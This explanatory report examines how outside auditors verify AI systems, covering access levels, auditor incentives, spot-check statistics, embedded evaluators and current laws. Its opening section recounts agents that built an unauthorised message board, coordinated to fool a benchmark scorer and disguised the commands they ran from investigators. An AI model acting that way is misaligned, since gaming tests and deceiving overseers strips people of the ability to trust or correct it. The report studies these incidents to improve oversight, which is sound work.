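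The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They worked mainly from a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The message board copy contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI chose most of what the investigators saw. It set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later another 1,196, partly overlapping with the first set, from agents that had used the message board. The investigators could request more data, and OpenAI invited them back twice to examine it, but they could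 not search its systems themselves. The extra time and data helped them correct a mistake. Until their third visit, they had thought that "PHASEONE", an agent's name that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some project.

They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it, rather than stealing the answers.

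METR checked whether OpenAI's selection was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor at the insurer could run a similar check by drawing 100 disputed bills from the hospital group's files and looking for each one in the insurer's data. That check would be stronger because the hospital group keeps its own bills, whereas OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

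The investigators could not verify OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed nothing to contradict it. The agents had also interfered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not exclude subtler ones. An AI company's records differ from a grocer's sales ledger in that the system under investigation may be able to alter them, even if every employee is honest.

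The investigators also relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading, because no human could read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), in six days. The model made mistakes, some of which they took a while to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found no specific case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

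The agreement also excluded several matters, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's plans to prevent another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew on the outside assessment, but METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it, so its involvement is not an endorsement of OpenAI's account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where indicated in the text.

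The biggest gap was that the investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. They had raw reasoning and staff interviews, which few outsiders get, but lacked the query access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum. They could still establish a good deal about what had happened, since logs are often the best evidence of the past. They could not test how the same model would act in different circumstances. In the insurer's case, an auditor could establish from good records how many claims the model refused in May, but would do much better with queries when predicting its errors on next year's claims.

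### What access costs the company

Companies take on risk at every rung of access. Hurel and colleagues, whose report comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, lay this out in an Access–Risk Matrix. They built it through three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all, with financial support from Google. The matrix rates each combination of access and risk. "High" means that the access is a primary means of the attack, "medium" that it meaningfully helps, and "low" that it contributes indirectly or to a limited extent. Part of it looks like this:

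| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing test data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

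The ability to change the model's internals carries the most risk overall, while queries and test results carry the least. But even queries rate "high" for getting past safeguards, because someone who can send many inputs can look for one that gets through, such as a fraudulent claim that the insurer's model approves. Test results, which a metadata auditor would also see, rate "high" for accidental exposure. A leaked report that lists the kinds of claims the model wrongly approves would help a fraudster without access to the model.

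Some of these dangers have already happened. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Other entries in the matrix are hypothetical, and Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative. They also had frontier models in mind, and a foreign intelligence service has less reason to steal a health insurer's claims model, though a criminal gang might want it.

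The controls they recommend include credentials that expire automatically, secure environments from which nobody can export data, logs of the auditor's sessions, and company reviews of its queries. The last two work against the audit. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests, so that it can't prepare its model for them. If the insurer logs the auditor's 400 claims to guard against theft, it also has a copy of the test. The auditor can write 400 new claims next year, but then it has to pay someone to work out the correct answers again.

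## What makes an auditor's word worth trusting?

If an auditor runs its own claims through the insurer's model, the hospital group no longer has to trust the insurer's test record. But it does have to trust the auditor, because it did not watch this test either and sees only the reported result. This is an improvement only if the auditor had less reason than the insurer to shade the result, or would have found it harder to get away with doing so.

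### The company pays, chooses and sets the terms

The insurer usually hires the auditor. An auditor who reports an error rate of 7% may lose the insurer's business next year, and other insurers may hear about it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes some less obvious ties. An auditor's staff may own shares in the company they audit, particularly if they used to work there and cannot sell yet, or they may hope for a job there later. The paper cites Arthur Andersen as a warning. The firm audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud.

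Audit results can mislead even when every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors differ in strictness and in the luck of their samples, so that a model over the 5% limit has a 20% chance of passing with any one of them. If the insurer commissions three audits and publishes the most favourable, the hospital group has a 49% chance of receiving a misleading pass.

An auditor who refuses the company's money still faces pressure, because testing anything requires the company's permission. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators (the AI industry's usual word for outside testers of models) have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

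The company also decides how long the auditor gets. Before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received only four days. SecureBio noted in its disclosure that 20 or more are often necessary under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

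### Fathom's case for licensed verifiers, and Scholl's against

Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, wants governments to set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license "independent verification organisations" to check compliance. AI developers could choose to join, and those certified by a licensed verifier would gain partial protection from some kinds of liability. A verifier that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the scheme would keep factual questions apart from political ones. In the insurer's case, legislators would set the 5% limit, and specialists would measure whether a model met it. Verifiers would compete, which should give them a reason to develop better tests.

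The policy analyst Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. He compares the scheme to credit ratings before the 2008 crash, when banks bundled loans and paid rating agencies to grade the bundles. If an employee at one agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Those agencies had government certification too. Strict agencies lost customers immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came a decade or so later and never threatened to put the agencies out of business.

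Fines for bad audits can also be small. Scholl cites the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who paid $745,000. Suppose a verifier makes $100,000 a year from the insurer and expects to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report then puts $500,000 at risk. Even if a lenient report had a 50% chance of leading to a $745,000 fine, the expected cost would be about $370,000, and it would come years later.

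Concern for its reputation is supposed to keep an auditor honest. Scholl accepts that Andersen's clients left it after Enron, but the threat of losing them had not kept the firm honest beforehand. He adds that governments have since chosen not to destroy large accounting firms, because so few remain.

Demanding customers might keep verifiers strict. People buying a building want strict fire inspections because they would be inside if it caught fire. Scholl doubts that all AI buyers will behave this way, since much of the harm may fall on other people and some buyers may take light oversight as a sign that a company cares about features. The hospital group would want a strict audit because it is left with the unpaid bills, but an employer who buys the insurer's policies for its staff might prefer a lower premium.

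Fathom's scheme depends on the government discovering a bad verifier in time to revoke its licence. It might do so if a model wrongly refused insurance claims, because appeals would pile up within months. But if a very capable model caused a rare disaster, the disaster itself could be the first clear evidence that the verifier was lax. Scholl's objection is therefore strongest against certifying the most powerful systems. An earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would have let private regulators impose meaningful penalties on developers. Scholl notes that Fathom's version lacks this, so a verifier's main way to penalise a developer is to give up its own revenue.

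Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that Fathom expects to improve testing. An experiment on Indian factories suggests another way to reward auditors for good work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have to commission an environmental audit every year, and each used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) report a two-year experiment in which they and the state regulator changed these arrangements for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

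The researchers assigned auditors to the chosen plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then visited a random sample of plants and re-measured the same pollutants. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old arrangements, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was about 59%. Auditors under the new arrangements were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also polluted modestly less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because a regulator received the more accurate reports and could act on them.

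The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not cleanly separate the effect of random assignment from that of the pay or the re-measurement. Still, the second year's pay partly addresses Scholl's objection, because an auditor whose income depends on accuracy has a reason to measure well even if it never competes for a client. But this kind of pay rewards using existing tests carefully, not inventing new ones.

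The insurer's case is similar to Gujarat's. In both, the auditor reports a number that is compared with a limit, and the company would like that number to be just under the limit. A second tester can submit the same claims and compare the answers. Many people can check a claim against a policy, so a regulator would have a pool of auditors to choose from.

Less of the Gujarat design carries over to the most capable general-purpose models. A technician can check a soot reading by measuring again, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model would deceive its developer. The researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators go from testing a model to testing a system or several interacting agents. Qualified auditors are also few and specialised, so assigning them at random could send biologists to test hacking skills. The plants in Gujarat had to submit to an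 audit, whereas AI companies mostly admit evaluators voluntarily and could turn away one they had not chosen.

### How much a spot check can catch

A checker can re-measure a random sample of records against the model instead of repeating the whole audit. Suppose a share q of the records is false and the checker re-measures k records. Each sampled record is true with probability 1 − q, so all k are true with probability (1 − q)^k, and the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

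Suppose the insurer's test file has 1,000 entries, each showing a claim, the model's decision and whether that decision was right. The model made 60 errors, a rate of 6%. Somebody has relabelled 20 of the errors as correct to report a rate of 4%, so q is 2%. If the auditor re-measures 100 entries, they have about an 87% chance of catching at least one of the 20. At fifteen minutes an entry, that takes 25 hours instead of the 250 needed for the whole file. Re-measuring about 150 entries would raise the chance to 95%.

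A single false record is much harder to find. If one entry in 1,000 is false, a random sample of 100 will include it only 10% of the time. Missing it hardly matters in the test file, because one changed entry moves the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point. It matters a great deal if each record describes something different, such as one of the insurer's model versions, and the false one shows a passing test for the version now deciding cancer claims. An auditor should pick out such high-stakes records to check and randomly sample the rest.

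The same arithmetic shows how many random checks would deter lying. In the earlier example, the insurer no longer gained from lying once the chance of exposure passed 20%. A dozen checks are enough to reach that level if 20 of 1,000 entries are false, but the auditor would need more than 200 if only one is.

These figures assume that re-measurement always exposes a false record. If the model gives slightly different answers each time, or the insurer has a plausible excuse for a mismatch, the auditor may recognise only half of the false entries it draws. The chance of catching at least one in 100 draws then falls from 87% to 63%. The figures also assume that the insurer hands over the file before it learns which entries the auditor will pick. Spot checks can't detect omissions. If the insurer files only the best of ten tests, q is zero, and no number of checks will reveal the other nine.

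Someone who wants to check the auditor, as the technicians in Gujarat did, should rerun the model on the same claims the auditor used. This shows whether the auditor reported what the model did. A fresh sample of 100 claims from a model that errs 4% of the time will usually contain one to eight errors, so it could neither confirm nor refute the auditor's figure.

### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

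AI companies have recently offered a different remedy, bringing outsiders in for longer. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's first partner for in-house safety evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, although it thought the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter that set minimum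 conditions for independence, including that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the AI company.

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, comes closer to meeting that test. It takes no money from AI companies or their staff, and Redwood Research confirms that the investigators accepted no payment from OpenAI for the incident review. METR can afford this because of its donors, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. But AI companies give it free access to models and computing, and METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

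Critics also point to personal ties. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has heavily funded AI risk research. The data scientist Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds similar connections across the AI Evaluator Forum, the twelve research organisations behind AEF-1. Few people learn how to test these models without having worked at a company that builds them, so some overlap is hard to avoid. The donors' influence could also work in either direction, since a donor who fears AI might welcome alarming results that a donor with shares in an AI company might not.

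By mid-November, several evaluators had agreed terms that differ a good deal, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
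| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings on risk, without a veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in a risk report | What Anthropic approves |
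| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, over four months | Two reports, subject to redaction requests; Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected safety tests, over six weeks | Its findings on released models, subject to redaction requests; nothing about internal-only models |

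Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Its full findings, including those on internal-only models, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on too much of what the evaluators examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that the evaluators are well chosen and the work is valuable, but that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replies in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships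 over time.

Even under the most generous terms, readers have to rely on the evaluator's word. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe which evidence they affected. Without that right, readers couldn't have known how much of the case was missing. They still couldn't check the reasoning, so METR's funding and connections matter more than they would if the evidence were public.

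### The OpenAI dismissals

An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk to outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom said the company had linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides.

Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical point of contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Jasmine Wang said she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed the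 access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI replied that all three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter to its safety leadership, including that it keep its promise to embed evaluators. METR declined to comment.

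Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. If the researchers did leak secrets, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act. But whatever the real cause, an unexplained dismissal makes silence the prudent choice for remaining staff when they talk to an evaluator. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would express support for openness whether or not it meant it, so the statement offers little reassurance. He gives more weight to the letter's request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

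The rules that OpenAI agreed with Apollo six weeks later are at least explicit, but they don't protect a nervous employee. According to NPR, if Apollo's team is approached by someone OpenAI has not pre-approved, it must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. If a claims manager without pre-approval went to an auditor under these terms to report that an insurer sends expensive claims to a second, harsher model, the insurer would find out who had come forward before the auditor heard about the second model.

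### Proposed safeguards

The easiest safeguard is disclosure, but it works only if the forms cover the relevant conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A stricter form could cover these gaps, but it could hardly remove the influence of future access, since every evaluator hopes the company will invite it back.

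Koivula and Tlaie would therefore stop AI companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Each company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, to a common fund that selects and pays the auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and auditors would rotate after a set period. Auditors would no longer depend on the particular company they audit, but all the money would still come from the industry. If every contributor prefers lenient audits, the fund's managers may face the same pressure the auditors once did, so it matters who appoints the managers.

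Other proposals concern what the auditor can find and say. In October METR asked developers to let auditors interview staff privately, publish promptly and be open about limits on their access. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which auditors can report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. The researchers' letter asks companies to admit several evaluation groups on equal terms, which would make it harder for a company to rely on a single friendly auditor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality.

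An oversight body for auditors could enforce these rules. The US Congress created one for accounting in 2002, after Enron. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. An equivalent for AI might accredit auditors, assign them to companies, pay them from the pool and hear complaints from both sides. The experience of the credit-rating agencies suggests that accreditation alone isn't enough. Following the example of Gujarat, the body could also rerun 100 claims from each of the insurer's audits and publish how often each auditor's results failed to match. The hospital group could then check an auditor's track record instead of relying on the firm's name.

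To do this, the body would need access to the version of the model that the auditor tested. The insurer would have to keep that version and give a second group of outsiders access to it, though it was reluctant to admit the first.

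## Do current laws and standards require the auditor to see the model?

Few laws entitle an outside auditor to query a model, and fewer entitle anyone to access its weights. Several laws require or recognise audits that someone could complete from records alone. The table lists the main regimes as of November 2026.

| Regime | Who audits | What the auditor has a right to see | What the result covers |
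|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | The company | Its own documentation | The company's declaration about one system |
| EU AI Act, outside assessment | A notified body, which a national authority has approved | Documentation, and datasets where relevant; the trained model as a last resort | One identified system and the company's quality management |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Any independent auditor | Selection or score data by sex and ethnic group | One hiring tool over one period |
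| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors; verifiers that the state designates | No minimum | Internal controls, processes or systems |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent third party | Evidence of compliance with the act | The developer's compliance with the act |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Nothing enforceable | Internal controls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Policies, records and staff | A management system |

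### The European Union: documents first, the model last

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Annex III does not list claims handling, so the insurer could argue that its model is not high-risk unless the model's output also feeds into premiums.

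For almost every use on the list, the company assesses itself. Under Annex VI it checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it built and monitors the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider takes part, so even if the Act covered the insurer's model, the hospital group would receive only the company's own claim, without independent assurance.

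The Act requires outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly for products that already needed outside assessment and for some biometric systems. Even the maker of a biometric system can usually assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written to match the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the areas in which a notified body can seek approval. The list covers regulated products and three kinds of biometric system, but not insurance, hiring or credit.

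The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the conditions under which a notified body may see more than paper.

1. The body examines the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
3. It may ask the company for further evidence or tests. If the company's own tests do not satisfy it, the body must itself carry out adequate tests, "as appropriate".
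4. It gets access to the trained model, including the relevant parameters, only if it needs this to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and makes a reasoned request. The law on trade secrets still applies.

It is unclear how the third and fourth steps fit together. The third seems to allow something like black-box access, since a body could hardly test a system without running it. If so, the strict conditions of the fourth mainly protect the weights. But the fourth step refers to access to "the training and trained models" in general, and a company that wanted to keep the body out could argue that this includes queries. The duties do not apply yet, so no court has had to decide.

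Access to the testing data is already more than most metadata auditors get. If the insurer had to hand over the claims it tested the model on, along with the model's decisions, a notified body could catch errors that had been relabelled as correct, but not tests the insurer had left out.

The certificate lists the company, the system, the body's conclusions and any conditions. The company must tell the body about changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment. The body may visit the company's premises. It must also audit the quality management system periodically, and can run further tests during those audits. If a company replaced version 3.1 with 3.2 without telling the body, the certificate would still describe 3.1 until the body discovered the change during a visit or audit.

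The omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market before its date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could put a model into use in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without any assessment under these rules.

The Commission has stronger powers of its own. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train for many different tasks. It can do this to judge compliance when the developer has supplied insufficient information, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through an API (a connection that lets software query the model) or by other means, including access to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the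 evaluation. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

The omnibus extends this approach to some finished systems. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to explain the system and give access to it, enter the company's premises, question staff and appoint outside auditors. A company that obstructs an investigation risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers could cover a claims assistant that OpenAI built on its own model and sold to insurers, but not a model that an insurer trained itself.

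If such a system is high-risk and needs outside assessment before sale, the Commission must assign the work to notified bodies. The company no longer chooses who assesses it, which removes one of the auditor's conflicts of interest, but the company still pays the notified body directly.

### New York City: a bias audit from a spreadsheet

New York City's Local Law 144 requires much less, since its bias audits rely on a hiring tool's past decisions. The auditor needs no licence but must be independent of the employer and of the vendor that made the tool. The employer must publish a summary of the audit before using the tool.

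The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 120 of 400 male applicants and 72 of 300 female applicants for interview, the selection rates are 30% and 24%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

- Men: 120 ÷ 400 = 30%
- Women: 72 ÷ 300 = 24%
- Impact ratio for women: 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80

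The auditor does the same for ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and ethnicity. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

A company that is free to leave out a bad quarter can change the ratio a good deal. Suppose it left out autumn, when the tool put forward 30 of 100 men but only 12 of 100 women. With autumn included, the rates are 150 out of 500 for men (30%) and 84 out of 400 for women (21%), so the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Both ratios are correct for the data behind them. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, so leaving out autumn would keep the company out of that range. Readers couldn't work out the missing quarter's figures from the summary's note about excluded data.

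The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool selects the right people. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would score close to 1.0. An insurer could approve 80% of men's claims and 80% of women's, for a perfect ratio, while wrongly refusing one in ten valid claims from each. To detect these errors, the hospital group would need to know the correct decision for each claim, which Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to establish.

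Employers have largely ignored even this modest duty or decided that it doesn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required disclosures of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and doesn't have to publish anything if it decides the tool isn't. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

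In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. So few complaints are unsurprising, because rejected applicants rarely know that software made the decision, let alone that the law required an audit of it. A patient whose insurer refused a claim would be in much the same position, but a hospital group that handles thousands of claims might notice a pattern.

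### Illinois and California in 2026

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require the largest frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law with California's and New York's laws and parts of the EU's AI Act, which generally rely on developers to assess themselves and disclose the results. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but the audit requirement starts a year later.

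Under Illinois's AI safety act, an auditor checks each year whether the developer complies with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act mainly requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a transparency report before releasing a new model, and report serious incidents (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An auditor can check much of this from documents, interviews and incident logs. For example, if the framework promises a certain test before release, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran it. But a developer that promised too little could keep all its promises and still release a dangerous model.

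California passed two laws in September 2026. The first, SB 813, has the state designate "independent verification organisations", the name Fathom uses in its proposal for licensed verifiers. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is weaker than Fathom's scheme in several ways. No company has to hire a verifier, and no one gains protection from liability, because an audit is relevant in court but does not settle the case. The law defines the relevant audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. An auditor might well query a model to judge whether those controls work, but the law does not give it the right to do so.

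The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the audit report must describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available to the auditor. An auditor that saw only metadata could therefore register and issue reports, but it would have to disclose that it never saw the model if that counts as a material gap, as it surely should for an error rate. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so a later investigator could retrace the work.

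Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it are more likely to do the least they can. If he is right, companies will seldom volunteer access that the law doesn't require. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, argues that strong requirements can prevent audits done for show. Both could be right, because much depends on whether the requirements include access to the model.

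An older California law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024, does apply to models like the insurer's. Health plans that use AI to review whether care is medically necessary must let state regulators inspect the tool. The law gives no such right to an auditor hired by the insurer or the hospital group.

### The November recommendations and the White House accord

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom also asked four experts to advise on stronger rules. They included Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the earlier proposal for private regulators. The state released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in mid-November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for the largest developers. It also recommends that companies undergo independent testing through training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading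 AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would have "sufficient access" to the models and would send regulators their unredacted findings. A regulator with no stake in the company could then read the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, but the public still could not.

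CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also suggests officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. None of this is binding unless the legislature acts, and legislators cannot introduce bills until 7 December. They would also have to define "sufficient" access. An ordinary customer account gives an auditor enough access to measure an error rate, but hardly enough to judge whether a model would deceive its developer.

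At the federal level, companies have so far only made promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so each company can agree with its auditor on what the auditor sees. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would add testing requirements to federal law, but it had not reached a committee vote when Jefferson Public Radio described it in October.

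### Standards that certify an organisation

Companies often seek certificates because customers ask for them, even when the law doesn't require them. The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews that govern its use of AI. Auditors from a certification body read documents, interview staff and sample records. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and which of the standard's suggested controls to apply, though it must justify leaving any out.

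ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often a model may be wrong. The insurer could test its model properly, record an error rate of 9%, enter it in the risk register, assign a manager to improve it, and deserve its certificate. An insurer with an honestly reported 9% might even have a better management system than one with a doubtful 4%. The hospital group could learn from the certificate that the insurer has a process for noticing errors, which is useful, but not whether the model meets the 5% limit.

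The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards, goes into more technical detail in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which tell auditors how to check companies that develop AI models against a long list of controls. On secure development, for example, the guidelines have the auditor obtain an inventory of models, compare it with the logs of training runs to see whether any are missing, and pick a sample. That comparison might have found a model like Acme's undeclared classifier. But for each model in the sample, the auditor only reviews records to check that the company, or someone it hired, tested for bias and resistance to attack.

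### Certificates that rest on other certificates

The same guidelines also tell the auditor to obtain other auditors' reports and certificates, such as a SOC 2 report or a certificate for ISO 42001 or ISO 27001, the equivalent standard for information security. This is often sensible, because a cloud provider could hardly admit an auditor from every customer, and one careful audit can serve them all better than many hurried ones. The guidelines also have the auditor check that the earlier audit covered the systems in question and that the company fixed the problems it found.

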